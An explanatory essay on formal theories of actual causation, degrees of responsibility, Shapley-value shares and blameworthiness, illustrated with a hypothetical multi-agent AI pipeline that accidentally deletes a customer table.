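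If the model includes delete calls, even the modified definition makes the router a cause. Subagent 2 issued no call, and the definition lets an investigator hold that fact fixed. Nothing would then have been deleted if the router had picked subagent 2. A normality ranking can rule this out, because a subagent that receives an approved list and ignores it is less normal than what happened. It can also rule out the missing permission, if subagents normally have it.

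In an unpublished 2014 manuscript that Halpern describes, Schumacher found a case where the normality ranking doesn't help. An engineer must send a train down one of two tracks, but both are blocked, so the train can't arrive either way. Similarly, suppose a router must choose one of two subagents to restore lost records, and neither has permission. The older definitions count the router's choice as a cause of the failure, because an investigator may suppose that the subagent it didn't choose had permission. The ranking allows this supposition because it makes the world more normal.

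Halpern considers this a "non-problem" for the modified definition, under which the choice is not a cause. But the choice is still part of a joint cause with subagent 2's lack of permission, and the ranking does not change that, so an investigator who lists parts of causes would still list the router.

### A backup that invited the deletion

Two bodyguards want to appear to have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the second adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is there, so the victim lives. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, most people, though by no means all, judge that the antidote did not cause the victim to survive, because without it the second bodyguard would not have added the poison. Hall calls cases like this short circuits.

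A storage policy could produce the same pattern. A guard agent backs up the customer table. A cleanup agent deletes any table that has a fresh backup, so it deletes the original, and the records survive in the backup. Let G be 1 if the guard makes the backup, K be 1 if the original stays in place, and S be 1 if the records survive. Then K = not G, and S = G or K because the records survive if either copy exists.

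Under all three definitions, the backup is a cause of the records' survival, because the records would be lost if K were held at 0, its actual value, and the backup were removed. But the backup only protected the records from a deletion that it had itself caused.

The same equations, D2 = not D1 and H = D1 or D2, also describe executor 1 with a fallback agent that is always ready. They describe the router too, if the model includes subagent 2's call but leaves out subagent 1's, which just copies the router's choice. Most people would say that executor 1 caused the loss, but the usual view is that the router's choice and the backup are not causes. No definition that uses only the equations can agree with all three judgements.

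A normality ranking can separate them if it accounts for how the second bodyguard's action depends on the first's. Suppose the ranking instead treats "no antidote" and "no poison" as the typical values. The witness world, with poison but no antidote, is then more normal than the actual world, where the drink contains both, so the antidote is still a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this ranking a subtle mistake because it ignores the dependence. They rank the possible forms of the dependence instead. Never adding poison is the most typical, adding it only after the antidote comes next, and adding it regardless is the least typical. The witness world needs a bodyguard who adds poison regardless, so it is no longer at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause.

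They have an independent reason for the ranking, which is that murderous intentions are less typical than deceitful ones. They could give this reason to a sceptic who says they adjusted the ranking until it gave the answer they wanted. In the backup case, an investigator could cite the cleanup agent's written rule, because in the witness world the agent breaks that rule by deleting a table that has no backup.

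### Votes that implicate the dissenters

Some pipelines ask several agents the same question and act on the most popular answer. Suppose nineteen agents vote on what to do with the customer table, and seventeen vote to delete it while two vote to archive it. The two dissenters are not causes of the deletion under any of the definitions, because switching their votes could only have increased the majority.

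If the ballot has a third option, asking a human, which nobody chooses, the dissenters become causes of the deletion under the original and updated definitions. An investigator may suppose that eight of the seventeen votes for deletion had instead been votes to ask a human, which leaves nine votes for deletion, eight for asking and two for archiving. If one dissenter had then also voted to ask, deletion and asking would have tied at nine votes each, and deletion would not have won. Jonathan Livengood raised this objection with an election that ends 17–2–0.

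Halpern suggests two repairs for the older definitions. The modeller can make the votes of firm supporters exogenous, so that no investigator can vary them, or rank their defection as abnormal. The second repair is less reliable for agents than for voters with settled loyalties. If the seventeen agents run on the same model, a small prompt change might shift many of their votes at once, and it would be hard to call that abnormal.

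The modified definition needs neither repair. Any eight of the agents that voted for deletion form a joint cause, because archiving would have won by ten votes to nine if all eight had voted for it. The agents that did vote to archive are not part of any cause.

Brad Weslake's example is a lamp with three switches, each with three positions. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. When two match and the third does not, the third seems irrelevant, but it is a cause under the older definitions.

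Suppose three planners each name one of three archive tables, for January, February and March, and a cleanup tool runs if at least two name the same table. Planner 1 names January and the others name February, so the tool runs. Under the older definitions, an investigator can suppose that planner 2 had also named January. In that case, the tool would run if planner 1 named January but not if it named March, so planner 1's choice is a cause. The modified definition does not allow this supposition, so only the two February choices are causes.

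Halpern replies that the same equation fits another story with a different answer. Suppose three planners each name one of three tables to keep, and the tool runs if any table goes unnamed. This happens exactly when at least two planners name the same table. In the actual run, nobody names March. Planner 1's choice now seems relevant, because by naming January it helped leave March unprotected.

The modeller can distinguish the stories by adding a variable for each table. In the first story, each variable records whether at least two planners named the table, and in the second, whether none did. Planner 1's choice is then a cause only in the second story under all three definitions. The modified definition needs the extra variables too, because without them planner 1's choice is not a cause in either story.

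The last voting case comes from Clark Glymour and colleagues, who imagined five people on a ranch deciding whether to go on a round-up. In a pipeline, the voters could be a lead agent, a deputy and three workers. If the lead and the deputy agree, their vote decides. If the lead disagrees with all four others, the lead's vote decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The lead and the deputy vote to delete the table and the three workers vote to keep it, so the table is deleted.

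The lead's vote is a but-for cause of the deletion, but the deputy's is not. If the deputy had voted to keep the table, the lead would have been alone in voting for deletion, and the table would still have been deleted. Under the older definitions, all five votes are causes of the deletion, including the workers' votes against it. These definitions allow an investigator to suppose that the deputy had voted to keep the table. If a worker had then switched to deletion, the lead would no longer have been alone, and the majority would have kept the table. The worker's actual vote to keep the table therefore counts as a cause of its deletion.

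Under the modified definition, only the lead's vote is a cause by itself. But the deputy's vote and any one worker's vote form a joint cause, because reversing both would have saved the table. The deputy's vote and each worker's vote therefore have the same causal status, although the deputy and the workers voted on opposite sides.

Halpern's intuition is that the lead and the deputy caused the outcome. All three definitions give that result if the model includes variables for which rule decided the vote. But he also shows that describing the same voting rule differently, with variables to match, makes all five votes causes. If the code that counts the votes checks the rules one at a time, an investigator could read it to see which description fits.

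### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test in the 1980s, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, expresses this in structural models by reading each equation as a collection of causal laws. For example, the equation H = D1 or D2 contains the laws "if D1 then H" and "if D2 then H". A set of values is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whatever values the other variables take. Longer chains need a law at each step.

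When two executors delete the table at once, D1 = 1 is sufficient by itself for the loss, so executor 1 is a cause, and executor 2 is a cause for the same reason. When executor 2's call arrives late, it removes nothing, so the chain from that call to the loss is broken. The test therefore handles both cases without supposing that anyone acted differently.

Applying Wright's test to the plain equations of the other cases, without mechanism variables or a normality ranking, gives these results.

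| Event | Usual view | Original and updated | Modified | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter runs on a clean document | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Router's choice, with delete calls in the model | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Backup that led to the deletion | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Dissenter's vote, with an unused third option | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
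| Planner 1 names January for deletion | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Deputy's vote to delete | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Worker's vote to keep | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

The test handles the cases of the nineteen agents and the three planners well. Ten votes for deletion guarantee the result however the other nine agents vote, and adding a dissenter's vote to fewer than ten votes for deletion never guarantees it. Likewise, the two planners that named February were sufficient without planner 1.

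It does worse on the filter, which was sufficient for the records' survival even though they were in no danger. It also counts the workers as causes of a deletion they opposed, because the lead's vote and the three workers' votes together guarantee deletion however the deputy votes, but no longer do so if one worker's vote is left out. Adding the mechanism variables corrects both results, as it does for the older definitions.

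Wright's NESS test does not require a cause to make a difference. Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a definition that does. Their definition is equivalent to requiring that the event pass the NESS test in the actual situation and that the corresponding event fail it in at least one alternative situation. Under this definition, the router's choice is not a cause, because choosing subagent 2 would also have passed the test. The backup is not a cause either, because leaving the table without a backup would also have led to the records surviving.

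But it also clears executor 1 when a fallback is standing by, because the fallback would have deleted the table if executor 1 had done nothing. Beckers concedes that the definition mishandles both early and late preemption unless the model includes timing or probabilities. His counterfactual NESS definition weakens the difference-making requirement to correct this.

That correction introduces other errors, because the fallback, the router and the backup can all have the same equations. A definition based only on equations that counts executor 1 as a cause must also count the router's choice and the backup as causes in those models. Counterfactual NESS therefore handles preemption better than its predecessor, but handles switches and short circuits worse. It is probably still the better choice for a pipeline with fallback agents, since failing to identify the agent that destroyed the data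 is the more serious mistake.

Newer proposals have not settled the matter. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) introduces a definition that also covers models with chance, but states that the definition still has to give defensible verdicts across the many examples in the literature. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends actual causation beyond structural equations. It lets an investigator hold a true statement fixed if the statement belongs to a set chosen in advance, so the verdict depends on that set much as a verdict from structural equations depends on the variables.

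### What would justify a choice of variables or norms?

Whoever builds the model can change which companies appear in the findings, and the one-sided variable that would clear executor 2 is only one way to do it. The router's vendor would want a model that records only which subagent received the list, while subagent 1's vendor would prefer one that includes the delete calls. The reviewer's vendor would want "normal" to mean what usually happens.

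Halpern and Hitchcock consider the objection that norms make causation subjective. They reply that actual causation is a judgement about responsibility made after the fact, so nobody should expect it to be as objective as the equations. They also argue that people can defend and criticise a choice of norms on rational grounds, as lawyers do.

This is a reasonable account of how people use the word "cause", but it creates a problem in negligence cases, where causation and breach of duty are separate questions. An investigator who uses the reviewer's duty to decide both that its approval was a cause and that the reviewer was at fault counts that duty twice. Reporting the equations separately from the norms would at least make the double counting visible.

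The trace can help to justify the choice of variables in a causal model. Suppose agent A decides whether to delete one table, agent B independently decides whether to delete another, and both tables are deleted. A modeller could replace the variable for A's decision with one for whether the two agents agreed. The equations would still give the right values, because A's decision follows from B's decision and whether they agreed. But B's decision would now count as a cause of the loss of A's table, because if B had decided otherwise while the agreement stayed fixed, A's table would have survived.

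Hall, who devised an abstract version of this case, calls the result silly. Halpern replies that it would be correct if information really had travelled that way, for instance if the executor had received only B's decision and a report that the two agents agreed. A trace of the messages the executor received would show whether it had.

A modeller who adds a variable must be prepared to intervene on it. The variable "the filter removed a hidden instruction" meets this requirement, because an engineer could disable the removal step and leave the rest of the filter running. Halpern's abstract variables for the lamp and similar cases help distinguish one story from another, but they may have no physical counterpart, which makes them harder to defend as evidence.

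Adding new variables should also not change the relations among the old variables. Halpern calls a larger model a conservative extension if every setting of the old variables gives the same results as before. Giving the late executor a second, independent route to the loss would make it a cause, but the model would then describe a different pipeline.

Even a conservative extension can change a verdict. Halpern proves that if a single event is not a cause, such an extension can't make it one, provided that the model ranks any departure of the new variables from their equations in the actual context as abnormal. This would give investigators some protection against a party that keeps adding detail to the model until it implicates a rival. But the condition is strong, because after an incident the newly discovered variable may itself have been abnormal, such as a permission that somebody had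 revoked by mistake.

It must be possible to tell whether someone broke a norm without first knowing what caused the harm. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" fails this test, because whether a person broke it depends on what the person caused. A reviewer's duty not to cause data loss would be circular in the same way, but a duty to reject any list containing a table that someone had queried in the past month would not. If the company wrote that duty down before the run, nobody could have designed it to fit the result.

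## What does a degree of responsibility measure?

An investigator can know that a step caused a loss without knowing how much the step mattered. Suppose the company in the deletion story had three reviewers instead of one, and the executor deleted a listed table if at least two of them approved the list. All three approve, and the customer records are lost. A correct answer from the lookup tool would have saved the records, but a rejection from one reviewer would not have. Most people would probably say that the lookup mattered more than any single reviewer, but a definition of causation that only classifies each step as a cause or not a cause can't express that difference.

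Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed measuring a step's responsibility with a number that depends on how much else would have had to change before that step could decide the outcome.

### Counting changes

If X = x is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in the witness set that an investigator must move from their actual values to satisfy AC2. A but-for cause needs no such changes, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

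Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election between Mr. B and Mr. G. If Mr. B wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of his six supporters has degree 1, and the five who voted against him have degree 0.

The modified definition forbids changes to the witness set, so it needs a different count. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) sets out a version in which the degree of a single event is 1 divided by the combined size of the cause it belongs to and the witness set. If several such combinations exist, the smallest one counts. In the 11–0 election, any six voters form a joint cause with an empty witness set, which again gives 1/6.

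The two counts can differ when one event preempts another. In the late delete call case, the witness set for executor 1's call is T2 ("executor 2's call removed the table"), frozen at 0. The original count gives executor 1 degree 1 because freezing T2 does not change its value. The modified count includes the frozen variable and gives 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also get 1/2 for the matching rock-throwing case if the investigator is not allowed to suppose that Billy's accurate throw misses. Anyone who reports a degree should therefore say which version produced it.

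For the three reviewers, both versions agree.

| Event | What else must change | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction names no exclusions | Nothing | 1 |
| Lookup reports the table as unused | Nothing | 1 |
| Planner lists the table | Nothing | 1 |
| Executor issues the delete call | Nothing | 1 |
| Any one reviewer approves | One other reviewer rejects | 1/2 |

If five reviewers decide by majority and all five approve the list, two others would have to reject it before one reviewer's vote could change the outcome, so each reviewer has degree 1/3.

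### Should more reviewers mean less responsibility for each?

Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a system that must eventually grant every request and that issues three grants after a single request. Each grant has degree 1/3 for meeting the requirement, because the system would still meet it if any two grants failed.

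Low degrees are desirable when the engineer wants the outcome, but when the outcome is a loss, they mean that it was hard to prevent. If five reviewers each have degree 1/3, the company would have lost its records even if any two of them had done their job.

The lower number correctly describes each reviewer's power over the outcome, since one reviewer out of five can do less than a sole reviewer. It is a poor guide to how well the reviewer performed, because each made the same mistake about the same list, however many others made it too. If a company penalised its suppliers according to these degrees, a supplier could reduce the penalty on each reviewer by adding more reviewers that approve everything. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often does not reduce a wrongdoer's responsibility just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

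Some measures avoid this dilution. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) considers a vote between a harmful option and an acceptable one, in which no voter knows how the others will vote. Under two of its measures, everyone who votes for the harmful option is fully responsible, however the others voted, because each took the risk of casting the deciding vote. Each reviewer would therefore get 1, whether there were three reviewers or fifty. This suits reviewers that work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. It is less convincing if they vote in turn and the third can see that two have already approved, because its vote can no longer change anything.

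### Why degrees are not shares

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, because each is measured separately for one event, and several events can each be critical. The degrees add up to 5.5 in the three-reviewer case, 6 in the 6–5 election, and a little under 2 in the 11–0 election. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, remarks that the degree doesn't behave like a probability at all.

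If an insurer split a loss by dividing each degree of responsibility by the total, the shares would depend on which parties the model included. Each reviewer would owe 1/11 of the loss in the current model. If the model also included the orchestrating agent, which passed on the instruction, the total would rise to 6.5 and each reviewer would owe 1/13, even though nothing about the reviewers or the loss had changed.

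The degree also doesn't reflect how many others were equally critical. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The degree also does not reflect how large a contribution was. Halpern describes two voters who both support Mr. B, one with a block of 8 votes and one with a block of 3. If neither can split a block, only the first voter is a cause, with degree 1. If they can split their blocks, the second voter is also a cause, because its 3 votes would decide the election if the first voter had split 4–4. This requires one change, so the second voter has degree 1/2. It would still have degree 1/2 if it held one vote and the first voter held a thousand.

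Weighting the variables is one possible remedy, but it helps only where there is redundancy. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They put both degrees of responsibility at 1/2 and suggest weights to make the first person more responsible. But by their own definition both degrees are 1, since removing either load alone would have saved the porch. Weights don't alter that, because nothing else needs to change for either load to make the difference. Halpern later gives a case where equal degrees seem right. If a third voter with 10 votes opposes the blocks of 8 and 3, Mr. B wins 11–10, and Halpern thinks many people would accept degree 1 for both supporters.

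Halpern also suggests counting how many changes would make a voter critical. The first voter could have cast its block in eight other ways, and three of them (3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) would let the second voter decide the result, so the second voter's degree of responsibility would be 3/8 instead of 1/2. Halpern cites some evidence that people judge responsibility in both ways. A 2010 study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado supports something like the original measure, and in a 2012 study by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, people also took account of how many ways someone could have become critical.

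### Dividing the loss with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does produce shares. It treats the participants as players who join one at a time, credits each with whatever its arrival adds, and averages over every possible order. For player i among n players, the share is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and v(S) is what S achieves without the others.

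In the three-reviewer case, the players are the instruction, the lookup and the three reviewers. The planner and executor are not players because they only carry out what the others determine. For any set S of players, let v(S) be 1 if the records are lost when the members of S behave as they did and all other players behave harmlessly, and 0 if the records survive. The loss then requires the instruction, the lookup and at least two reviewers. In each order of adding the players, the player that completes such a group gets all the credit.

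Five players can join in 120 orders. Each reviewer completes the group only if it comes fourth and another reviewer comes last, which happens in 2 × 6 = 12 orders. The instruction completes it if it comes last (24 orders), or if it comes fourth and a reviewer comes last (3 × 6 = 18 orders), for a total of 42. The lookup also completes it in 42 orders. Dividing by 120 gives shares of 0.35 for the instruction, 0.35 for the lookup and 0.10 for each reviewer, which add up to 1.

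The same calculation shows what happens as the company adds reviewers, if all of them approve and a majority is enough.

| Reviewers | Degree of each reviewer | Shapley share of each reviewer | Combined share of reviewers | Share of the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Each reviewer's share of responsibility falls quickly as reviewers are added, but their combined share hardly changes, so little responsibility shifts to the manager or the lookup tool. The combined share therefore addresses the worry about dilution better than the individual degrees do.

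With three reviewers, a reviewer has half the lookup's degree but less than a third of its Shapley share. The degree depends only on the nearest situation in which the reviewer would have been decisive, and one rejection by a colleague is enough to create it. The Shapley value averages over all situations, and in most of them the reviewer makes no difference to the outcome. An engineer who wants to know how close one reviewer came to being able to stop the deletion needs the degree, while an insurer who must divide a fixed sum needs something like the Shapley value.

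A drawback of shares is that they depend on who counts as a player. If the investigator also counts the planner and executor as players, each reviewer's share drops from 0.10 to about 0.05, while its degree stays at 1/2. The investigator must also decide what would have counted as harmless behaviour for each player and what would have followed from it, which for language-model agents usually means estimating the values by rerunning the pipeline.

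### Responsibility of a group

None of the three reviewers could have saved the records alone, but together they could have done so easily. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) argue that an earlier definition misses this because it is applied to one agent at a time. They define the blameworthiness of a group whose members could have coordinated to avoid the outcome, then use the Shapley value to divide it among the members. The three reviewers made identical contributions, so each would receive a third of the group's total.

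Whether a group could have coordinated depends partly on the pipeline's design. Reviewers that can exchange messages could have agreed to reject the list, while those confined to separate context windows could only have rejected it independently.

Another approach, presented in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* by Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, is to identify the smallest sets of simultaneous moves that suffice for an effect. For the three reviewers, these sets are the three possible pairs of approvals. When two executors delete a table at the same moment, each call is a sufficient set by itself, whereas under Halpern's modified definition the two calls are a joint cause.

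Karimian and colleagues also separate causal responsibility from strategic responsibility, which concerns what agents could have chosen to do. On their account, doing nothing is never an actual cause, but an agent that does nothing can still be strategically responsible. If a pipeline treats silence as approval, a reviewer that never responded would be responsible only in the strategic sense. However, a structural model with a variable for the reviewer's silence could count that silence as a cause.

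### Agents that act more than once

Unlike a voter, who acts once, an agent in a pipeline may act dozens of times. Triantafyllou and colleagues study teams of agents that make a series of decisions with only partial information. They adapt Chockler and Halpern's measure to whole agents by giving each agent a degree of m/k, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in a cause and k is the combined size of that cause and its witness set. If an agent takes part in several causes, its degree is the highest of these values.

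They show that an agent can lower this degree by being more determined to do harm. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first, but would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. To make the death depend on the first poisoning, the investigator has to hold fixed the fact that he did nothing at the second chance. That adds a variable to the witness set, so his degree is 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1. In the same way, programming an executor to try again whenever a table is still there could halve its degree for deleting the table. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting an agent's own actions when measuring the size of the witness set, which gives both assassins degree 1.

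They also object that the measure uses only one cause per agent, even though the number of causes an agent takes part in is evidence of its power over the outcome. They propose a weighted average of m/k over every combination of cause and witness set. They tested it on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, with two teams of two. In one drawn game, they found 19 combinations of changes that would have let the agents' team win. Methods that used more of this information assigned less responsibility to the first agent and more to the second, partly because the second agent had three alternative opening moves that could have led to a win and the first had two.

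In the deletion story, however, counting causes can make each reviewer in a larger panel more responsible than the lookup, even though correcting the lookup alone would have saved the records. With three reviewers, there are seven smallest sets of changes that would have saved the records: one each for the instruction, the lookup, the plan and the delete call, and one for each of the three pairs of reviewers. If every set has equal weight, the lookup gets 1/7. Each reviewer belongs to two pairs and gets half the credit for each, so it also gets 1/7. With five reviewers, there are ten groups of three instead of three pairs, so each reviewer still gets 1/7, twice the lookup's 1/14. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the weights open, so an investigator could choose others but would have to justify them.

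An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on the definition of causation used. In another example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. The modified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if both the antidote and the poison had gone into the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues think this is wrong, since the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. They propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. In the Goofspiel games, correcting for the problems they identified in existing definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method.

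### When an action only changes the odds

The measures so far treat every step as certain to work or certain to fail. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to systems that involve chance. Two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. They will crash unless at least one stops. If they braked, the first would fail to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

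Mu and Najib define the value of a group as the probability of a crash if its members stick to what they did and everyone else does the most to prevent it. This is 1 for both vehicles together, 0.6 for the first alone (since the second would then brake), 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for neither. The Shapley formula gives

- first vehicle: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second vehicle: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

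The shares add up to 0.88, because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained even if both had braked. The first vehicle is more responsible because it was better able to stop.

The same numbers would apply to two checking agents that miss 20% and 60% of bad deletions, if both skipped their checks and either could have blocked the deletion. The more capable checker would bear most of the responsibility. If the weaker one improved until it missed nothing, its share would rise to 0.6 and the other's would fall to 0.4. A supplier could therefore reduce its share of responsibility for this kind of failure by selling a worse checker. Ensuring that its checker always runs would be better for the supplier, because Mu and Najib's measure assigns no responsibility when both vehicles brake but still crash.

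Mu and Najib also consider agents that know how responsibility will be assigned and weigh it against their other rewards. Such agents have a reason to brake, but would also have one to exploit any flaw in the measure.

### Splitting one agent into two

A company can change how its software is divided without changing what the software does. We can use the original story with one reviewer to test whether this changes the company's responsibility. If the players are the instruction, the lookup, the reviewer and the executor, each has degree 1 and a Shapley share of 0.25.

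Suppose the executor's supplier splits the executor into two subagents, one that writes the delete command and another that runs it. Suppose instead that the reviewer's supplier replaces the reviewer with two reviewers, either of which can approve the list, and both approve it.

| Arrangement | Degree of each subagent | Supplier's combined share | Share of the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
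| Executor split, both parts needed | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reviewer split, either approval enough | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Splitting the executor does not change the degrees of responsibility, but it raises the executor's supplier's share of the loss, even though the pipeline does what it did before. The lookup tool's supplier would have an incentive to describe the executor in as much detail as possible.

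Splitting the reviewer into two is more worrying. A list now needs approval from only one of them, so the check is weaker. Yet each has half the single reviewer's degree of responsibility, and the supplier's share falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

Both problems disappear if the investigator treats everything a supplier controls as one agent. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' adaptation of the original measure, the two approvals form a joint cause of size two and both belong to the supplier, so m/k is 2/2 and its degree is still 1. If the supplier is a single player in the Shapley calculation, its share is still 0.25 after either split.

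Ownership isn't always the right way to group components. Three companies might each supply a reviewer built on the same language model with the same faulty prompt. The investigator can add a variable for the prompt. If correcting it would have made all three reviewers reject the list, the prompt has degree 1, even though each approval has only degree 1/2.

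## When does a cause also deserve blame or bear liability?

In the original deletion story, the manager's broad instruction, the lookup tool's false report and the executor's delete call each have degree of responsibility 1, because the loss required all three. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish them, though few people would judge them alike. The manager could have named exclusions, while the executor acted on a list that a reviewer had approved. The lookup tool is ordinary software that returned a wrong value, and blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a broken thermometer. Its maker may deserve blame for a separate act, such as selling the tool untested.

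A person can be the full cause of a harm and deserve no blame. Chockler and Halpern discuss a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may well be 0, because he did not know what the trigger would do.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what the agent believed before acting. The investigator lists every combination of model and context (M, u) that the agent considered possible, and gives each the probability that the agent gave it. The degree of blame for X = x is then

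Σ dr(M, u) × Pr(M, u)

where dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility that X = x would have for the outcome in that situation.

Suppose ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which rifle he has. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each man has degree of blame 1/10, because he considered ten situations equally likely and is responsible in only one of them. If the man with the live bullet had been certain that he had a blank, he would have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

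An investigator can apply the formula to a subagent without deciding whether it has a mind, by using the probabilities that its information would support. Suppose the participants in the deletion story start with these beliefs:

- The manager thinks the lookup tool has a 5% chance of misreporting the customer table, and the reviewer a 20% chance of missing the mistake.
- The reviewer sees the customer table on the list and puts the chance that it is still in use at 5%.
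- The executor sees only an approved list and puts the chance that a table on it is still in use at 1%.

Suppose also that some of them should have known better. Engineers had warned the manager that the tool was misreporting half of all live tables. The reviewer had been instructed to read the query log, which showed that staff had used the customer table that morning. The executor had no access to the log and had received no warning.

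| Participant | Degree of responsibility | Blame, on actual beliefs | Blame, on the beliefs it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Reviewer | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Executor | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The manager's first figure is 0.05 × 0.2, the chance that both safeguards fail, and the second is 0.5 × 0.2. The lookup tool has no row because it has no beliefs to put into the formula.

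A court would usually care about the last column. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor actually believed, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer would argue that the literature documented the danger and that the doctor should have checked. Given what the doctor would have believed after checking, the degree of blame is high.

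Investigators also have to keep their own knowledge out of the calculation. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying made the difference is 1/3, so Joe's degree of blame is higher in hindsight than when he sprayed. In the deletion story, hindsight would raise everyone's blame to 1, because anyone who knows the records are gone also knows every step was necessary. Legal theories have drawn on all three sets of beliefs (actual, proper and hindsight), so investigators who report a degree of blame need to state which set they used.

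### The cost of acting differently

The degree of blame does not account for how hard it would have been to act otherwise. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's inaction, but people do not usually blame Bob for it.

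Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first measure how much more likely the agent thought the outcome φ was under the chosen action a than under an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost more. With c for cost, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The overall degree is the highest value across all alternatives. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight.

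Suppose the manager could have listed exclusions in one minute, the reviewer could have read the log in ten, and the executor could have obtained a human's confirmation in fifty. Suppose also that each precaution would have worked. If N is 100 minutes and each agent is judged by the beliefs it should have had, the manager's blameworthiness is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099, the reviewer's is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, and the executor's is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. Choosing N requires a judgement about how far the delay from a precaution excuses an agent for not taking it, but no permissible value of N changes the order here.

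This measure depends only on the situation at the moment of decision, so the reviewer would be just as blameworthy if the delete call had failed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, along with intention.

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to act were that outcome going to happen anyway. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

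By this test, the manager clearly did not intend the loss of the customer records. The instruction was meant to free up storage, and the manager would have given it whether or not the records survived. The reviewer did not intend the loss either if its aim was to finish the review, since it would have approved the list either way. If the executor's aim was to clear every table on the list, it did intend the customer table to disappear. Whether it also intended the company to lose its records depends on whether the model has separate variables for the two events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless it hits one man on a loop of side track. Whoever diverts the trolley intends only the collision if the model separates hitting the man from his death, but intends the death if one variable stands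 for both.

### When everyone expects the harm anyway

Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and all 100 do. Each has blameworthiness close to 0 because he thinks his own catch makes almost no difference, although together they killed the fish.

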